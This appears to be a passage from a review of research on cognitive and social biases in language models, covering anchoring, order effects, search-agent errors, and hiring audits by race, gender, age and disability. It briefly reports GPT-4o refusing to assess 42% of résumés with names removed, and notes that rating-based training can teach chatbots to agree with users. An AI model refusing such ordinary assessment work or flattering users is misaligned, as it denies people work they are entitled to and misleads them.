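Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing effects to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thought can correct. If the same is true of models, those that reason at length before answering should be less biased. Kraishan found no reliable sign of this. In all four model families, the reasoning version was slightly more biased than the non-reasoning version, by an average of 0.03, which could be due to chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more.

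The experiment tested a narrower range of reasoning lengths than intended. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which takes less computation than long reasoning, reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The reduction was only about a tenth, however, and with so few scenarios it was not statistically significant.

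### Causes other than human text

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces cognitive biases in language models to three sources: pretraining text, the model's architecture, and training on ratings from biased people. Such ratings may, for example, teach a chatbot to agree with its user.

Most language models use *causal masking*, which means they process each word using earlier words but not later ones. If a prompt describes two loan applicants, the model processes the first description without access to the second, but processes the second with access to the first. This asymmetry exists before training, so the order of the applicants could affect the model's judgement even if perfectly rational writers had written all the training data.

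The order of options can have large effects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, three models from 2024 chose the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This doesn't prove that causal masking was responsible, because people often put the best or most important item first, and a model could also learn to favour the first option from their text. Nor does order always favour the first option. In one problem, Jev had to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk entirely and another that prevented more harm overall. It chose the one that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that option came second, and 65.6% when it came first.

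Prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced the models' preference for the first option but made their answers slightly worse on problems such as anchoring. This suggests that order effects and errors of judgement have different causes.

Huang and colleagues also tried to find the biases inside two of the models. They compared the models' internal activity under prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and calculated the direction in which the activity differed. Subtracting that direction while a model was answering reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Subtracting a random direction worked almost as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that they had found anything specific to a bias. In Qwen, subtracting the direction for judgement biases also cut scores on unrelated benchmarks by 19 percentage points.

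### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old, small or both. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though not the most powerful models of late 2026. The tested models made few of the classic errors on single questions.

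In the anchoring test, a model received a number from a random-number generator, 1.5 times too high or too low, before it estimated a quantity. On Jhang's index, 0 means that the number had no effect and 1 means that the estimate moved fully with it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had small scores. Part of the difference arises because GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini could already answer many of the questions. Similarly, a person who knows how many African countries belong to the United Nations has no reason to adjust the answer toward a random number.

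All the models were also nearly perfect at using *base rates*, which people often neglect, when the problem set out the numbers clearly. Suppose 1% of cases have a fault (the base rate), and a test flags 90% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones. A flagged case then has only an 8.3% chance of being faulty, because the many sound cases produce most of the flags. In a small follow-up with the problem written as a story, two weaker models did much worse. GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30.

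People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang found the reverse of this hindsight bias in the newer models, and Kraishan's study also found several biases reversed. When Jhang told the models the outcome and asked them to set it aside, they gave it a slightly lower probability than when they had not known it. Jhang also cites Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), who found the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's.

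Newer models do less well when they have to find the evidence themselves. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models search small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as who directed a fictional symposium. One document on the first page of results named the right person and another named the wrong one. Putting the document with the wrong name first raised the chance of a model giving that name by 45.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 points for Claude Opus 5. Order had no effect on either model when they received all the relevant documents in full.

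Relying on the first result is not always irrational. The agents could make only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. An agent that opened one document for each name had no good reason to prefer either, so choosing the first was no worse than tossing a coin. Ordinary search engines also try to put better sources first. Opus 5's reliance on the first result is harder to justify, because it usually didn't open the document that named the right person. It gave the wrong name in none of the 58 trials in which it opened that document, and in 43% of the 142 in which it didn't.

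Xiao and Yu also gave the agents a record of ten earlier steps down a dead end. Qwen3-Next always switched to a productive line of search when it had no record, and did so 87% of the time after ten irrelevant steps, but only 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Compared with irrelevant steps, the dead end lowered the rate by 15 percentage points for Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the human tendency to persist with a failing project. Psychologists have linked that tendency to personal responsibility for the original decision, but describing the record as the agent's own work rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. The agents may therefore just have been continuing a pattern in the text.

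In the last test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, while Opus 5 and two Sonnet models showed no detectable loss. GPT-5.6 Sol never adopted the user's answer once it had opened contrary evidence, but its searches returned such evidence much less often. One likely reason is that the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name mostly returned documents that supported it. By Russell and Norvig's standard, which includes information gathering, this is still a failure of rationality, but people's mistaken beliefs need not have caused it. Telling the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis improved its accuracy.

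## Whether language models inherit social prejudice

Language models learn from text in which people describe and judge one another, so they could learn people's prejudices, as much simpler programs have. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were, and names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans.

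People show similar patterns on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they sort words into categories. They tend to be faster when two categories they associate, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a key. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists disagree about what the test measures. An association also does not necessarily affect decisions, so researchers have tested whether it does by giving language models decisions to make, often about hiring.

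### The same application under different names

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 test of human employers, applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The gap was smaller when Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan) puts that gap at 1.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations, while *Monocultural Biases* puts it at 2.1 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) takes its human baseline from a review of 169 experiments in several countries. In those experiments, Black applicants got on average 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, disabled applicants got 41% fewer than others, and women got 4% more than men.

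Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, four for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Each model played the part of a hiring manager, read one profile at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. A similar test with 48,048 pairs compared men and women.

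| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
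| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-sounding names, and the only one that favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

Whether GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than human employers depends on how the two are compared. Its gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6-point gap found among human employers and about the same as the 2.1-point one. But it approved 91% of all profiles, including about 92% of those with White-sounding names and 90% of those with Black-sounding names. Black applicants therefore got only about 2% fewer interviews, compared with roughly 9% fewer callbacks in the experiment at 108 firms. They also got about a quarter more rejections from the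 model than White applicants did.

Some models with no significant racial gap still often gave the two applicants in a pair different answers. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 7.4% of pairs, about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini, but it favored each racial group about equally often. GPT-oss-120b, which also had no significant gap, advanced only 13% of applicants, and when it advanced at least one applicant in a pair, it rejected the other about six times in ten. Some of these differences may be random.

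### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference in its pretraining text, that post-training then overcorrected for this preference in later models, and that better methods have since reduced the overcorrection. The racial gap in OpenAI's models is consistent with this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But the study included only one model from 2023, and successive models differ in much more than post-training. It also didn't test any *base models*, which are pretrained but not post-trained.

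Even the direction of GPT-3.5's gender bias seems to depend on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry covered by JobFair, an earlier benchmark of résumé scoring. Gao and colleagues found the opposite.

Two studies from 2026 do compare base models with their post-trained versions. Wang and colleagues used ten matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations. The applicants had different qualifications, and each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and whether they had a disability. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each fact. For two applicants who differ in only one respect, the estimates imply:

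| Share of choices that go to | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The woman rather than the man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| The Black applicant rather than the White one | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| The disabled applicant rather than the other | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants, so post-training did not reverse a preference for White men in these models. Wang and colleagues say that post-training amplified the advantage of Black applicants by 413%. The percentage is so large because the original advantage was tiny.

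Much of the increase may also come from the models answering less randomly. The base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training made them far more responsive to qualifications too. Being a woman counted the same as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the post-trained models. Being Black counted the same as 0.9 extra years before post-training and 1.0 after. Measured against other qualifications, such as grades, the two advantages grew by about half at most. Measured against education, the penalty for disability shrank from 1.6 years to 0.9.

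*Monocultural Biases* used applicants' names to signal race instead of stating it, and compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from different companies. Three base models favoured White-sounding names, five favoured Black-sounding names and two favoured neither. After post-training, none significantly favoured White-sounding names. The gap in favour of White applicants fell from 7.1 points to almost nothing in Google's Gemma 3, and from 6.5 points to a 1-point gap against them in IBM's Granite 4. Gao and colleagues had this kind of change in mind. But Granite's base model did not detectably respond to how well applicants' job titles, degrees and skills suited the job, so its preference may be a poor guide to how it would judge a serious application.

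Post-training moved some of the other models away from favouring Black applicants. Olmo 3 favoured Black-sounding names by 2 points before post-training and had no gap afterwards, and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 lost a preference for them of about 3 points. Across all ten models, post-training shifted the gap by an average of 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but without Gemma and Granite the average shift is close to zero. Post-training can therefore reverse a racial preference, but there is little evidence that it usually turns a preference for White applicants into one for Black applicants.

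Newer models might also recognise the test. Gao and colleagues took the names for their test from the two famous experiments on human employers, and a great deal of text about discrimination discusses those experiments. Repeating the test with unpublished names would help check this.

### More women, but the same stereotypes

Olmo's developer publishes its models after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a bias appears. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four versions of Olmo 3 to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying the person's gender. They then used another model to classify the main character's gender.

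Training on example answers multiplied the odds that the character would be a woman by 2.31, compared with the base model. This multiplier rose to 2.77 after further training on people's preferences and to 3.14 after training on tasks with checkable answers. However, the differences between occupations remained. For example, if a base model made 40% of chefs and 1% of carpenters women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise these shares to 68% and 3%.

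The first increase is hard to interpret because the base model continued the opening of a story, while the others followed an instruction to write one. The later increases do not have this problem, but their margins of error overlap. Simple word counts do not explain the change either, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. If post-training caused the shift, it did so less directly than by showing the model more women in those jobs.

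*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also found that stereotypes persisted in a small version of Olmo 2. It used CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar sentence without the stereotype. A score of 50% would show no overall preference. The model's score hardly changed, from 59.1% after training on example answers to 59.9% after training on preferences and 59.4% near the end of post-training. CrowS-Pairs is one of the benchmarks that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, so the level of the score may mean little.

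### New penalties for age and disability

Post-training can also introduce a prejudice or make one worse. In *Monocultural Biases*, eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. Training Olmo 3 on example answers raised its penalty for being over 45 rather than under 35 from 5 points to 10, and later stages barely changed the penalty. That training on examples also removed the model's preference for Black-sounding names and made it better at matching applicants to jobs.

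The post-trained models also agreed with each other more. For 17.3% of applicants, at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate, up from 5.6% for the base models. The share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

The test may exaggerate prejudice against age itself. It signalled age by changing an applicant's graduation year while keeping their current job title the same. A senior engineer who graduated in 1999 has probably taken longer to reach that position than one who graduated in 2015, and an employer might consider this relevant. A name is more clearly irrelevant than a graduation year.

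Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the disability penalty in the examples used to train Olmo 3. About 110,000 of them concerned safety, and an automated classifier found that 5.8% of these mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The difference was larger for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 40% rarer for disability than for race. Developers may have written less about treating disabled people fairly, which could explain the penalty. But the evidence is a correlation among three groups in one model's training data. A better test would add examples about disability, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

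This penalty was much smaller than the one disabled applicants have faced from employers. The post-trained models selected disabled applicants 6% less often than others, while employers responded to them 41% less often. The comparison is rough because the models had to choose one of two applicants, while an employer can call back both or neither.

### Preferred for the job but paid less

A model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked separately whether to hire the applicant, how qualified the applicant was, and what salary to offer. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and usually rated her more qualified, but most offered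 her a lower salary.

The pay gap in the models' offers was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. The largest gap was 11 cents, for one model's offers in consulting, whereas women working full-time in the United States earned 16 cents less than men at the time. The researchers suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of discrimination. A request for a salary may look more like a request for a typical figure, and women's typical pay is lower. A model could then inherit a social inequality by accurately reporting it, even though it was asked what a particular applicant should be paid.

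Telling the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion reduced the bias in some tests and increased it in others. Asking them for reasons had the same mixed effect on bias, and also made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Hoffstedde and colleagues found that language models favored female names on Japanese-language résumés. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Identical résumés scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale with female names than with male names. All five models leaned this way, though the result for Llama was not significant. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so models that copied Japanese employers would be expected to favor men. However, the résumés were Western ones that a language model had rewritten in Japanese, so the test is better evidence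 of how the models respond to Japanese names than of how they would treat Japanese applicants.

An instruction to ignore gender made little difference. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap, as expected, because the two versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other clues to gender and race, and the models that Anzenberg and colleagues tested still scored racial groups differently with names removed. In Japan, removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the applications that had a placeholder instead.

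Some audits have found bias against Black men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred résumés with White-associated names in 85% of tests and put Black men at the greatest disadvantage. Those models ranked résumés by similarity to a job description rather than answering questions as chatbots do, which may partly explain why later audits conflict with the study. Webster also cites An and colleagues, who found that several leading chatbots gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Averaging scores across both sexes could hide the lower scores for Black men, because higher scores for Black women could offset them.

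### Prejudice that a name test can miss

A model may avoid an obviously prejudiced answer but still make the association behind it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 standard tests of prejudice, and it did very well. For example, when a question did not provide enough information to choose between two people, it said so 98% of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test by asking models to label each word in a list with one of two groups. The bias score is

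$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

where $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words stereotypical of group $a$ that the model labels with group $a$, and so on. In one test, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science or mathematics. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

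The eight models in the study showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and larger models tended to have stronger associations. But the task has no option for a word that suits neither group, and it may measure knowledge of a stereotype more than a tendency to act on it. The strongest racial associations also involved the words "black" and "dark", which have negative uses that aren't about people. The associations were weaker but still present for African and Arab names.

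Bai and colleagues therefore also had the models make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. A model that would approve both candidates for either job can still do this, so an employer who relied only on approval rates would miss it. For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict the later audits in which models favoured Black applicants.

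Language can also reveal a person's background when a name does not. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. One text began "I be so happy" and its counterpart "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. Three of the older model families associated African American English with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were among the top stereotypes of African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often for a defendant who used it.

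When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. The researchers conclude that training on human feedback hid the models' racism without removing it. Their tests with Appalachian English and with texts full of errors suggest that a general bias against non-standard English doesn't fully explain the models' responses to African American English.

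GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from the older models in many ways, so a more direct test is to measure one model's prejudice before and after training it on human feedback. *Aligning to What?* (2025) did this with Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The two models started with quite different prejudices about dialect, and the training barely changed either model's prejudice. Additional training on text in African American English had only a small effect. This is good evidence that the prejudice came from pretraining, although commercial developers do much more post-training than the researchers did.

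Prejudice in a language model can have causes other than hostile text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automatic filters for quality and offensive language remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining data. The dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The paper also cites a study in which reward models tended to score standard English higher. Post-training may therefore strengthen dialect prejudice even while it makes models' direct statements about race more positive.

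*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same method and found that models still judged speakers of African American English more harshly, especially when they saw texts in both dialects together. Naming the dialect widened the gap, whereas earlier work had found that mentioning race produced more positive answers. Training models to give matching texts the same score reduced the gap. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that reasoning before answering can also reduce implicit social bias, but only in some cases.

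### Inherited, corrected or unbiased

A gap in favour of Black applicants shows that a model does not simply copy employers' past decisions. The gap could still reflect human influence, since people also write the instructions and ratings used in post-training, and a model may learn their ideals of fair treatment as well as their habits. The gap is not an example of the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, which requires data on the outcomes of a prejudiced person's choices. The evidence that models inherit prejudice is strongest for dialect and for stereotypes about occupations, where the models' associations resemble those in human writing and largely survive later training.

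A reversed gap is also weak evidence that developers have corrected a prejudice. Suppose a bank's chatbot should approve half of the applicants in each group. It approves 53% of 500 applicants whose names show that they belong to group B, but only 47% of another 500 whose dialect is the only sign that they do. Overall, it approves half of these applicants, so an audit of approval rates finds no gap. But 15 people got loans because of their names, and 15 were refused because of their dialect. Removing the chatbot's preference for the names would correct the first error but create an overall gap.

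In a paired test, a 3-point gap in favour of Black applicants is as much a bias as a 3-point gap against them, and Gao and colleagues consider both undesirable. Someone with a different standard might defend a small preference as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. That defence would be more convincing if an employer had openly chosen the preference and its size. In the audits, the size depends on which model the employer uses, and the same post-training that favours some disadvantaged groups can penalise others.

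A model may show no gap between names because it is bad at judging applicants. When Webster audited eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A coin toss would also pass a paired test on average, so equal treatment of names tells an employer little unless the model can also recognise a good applicant.
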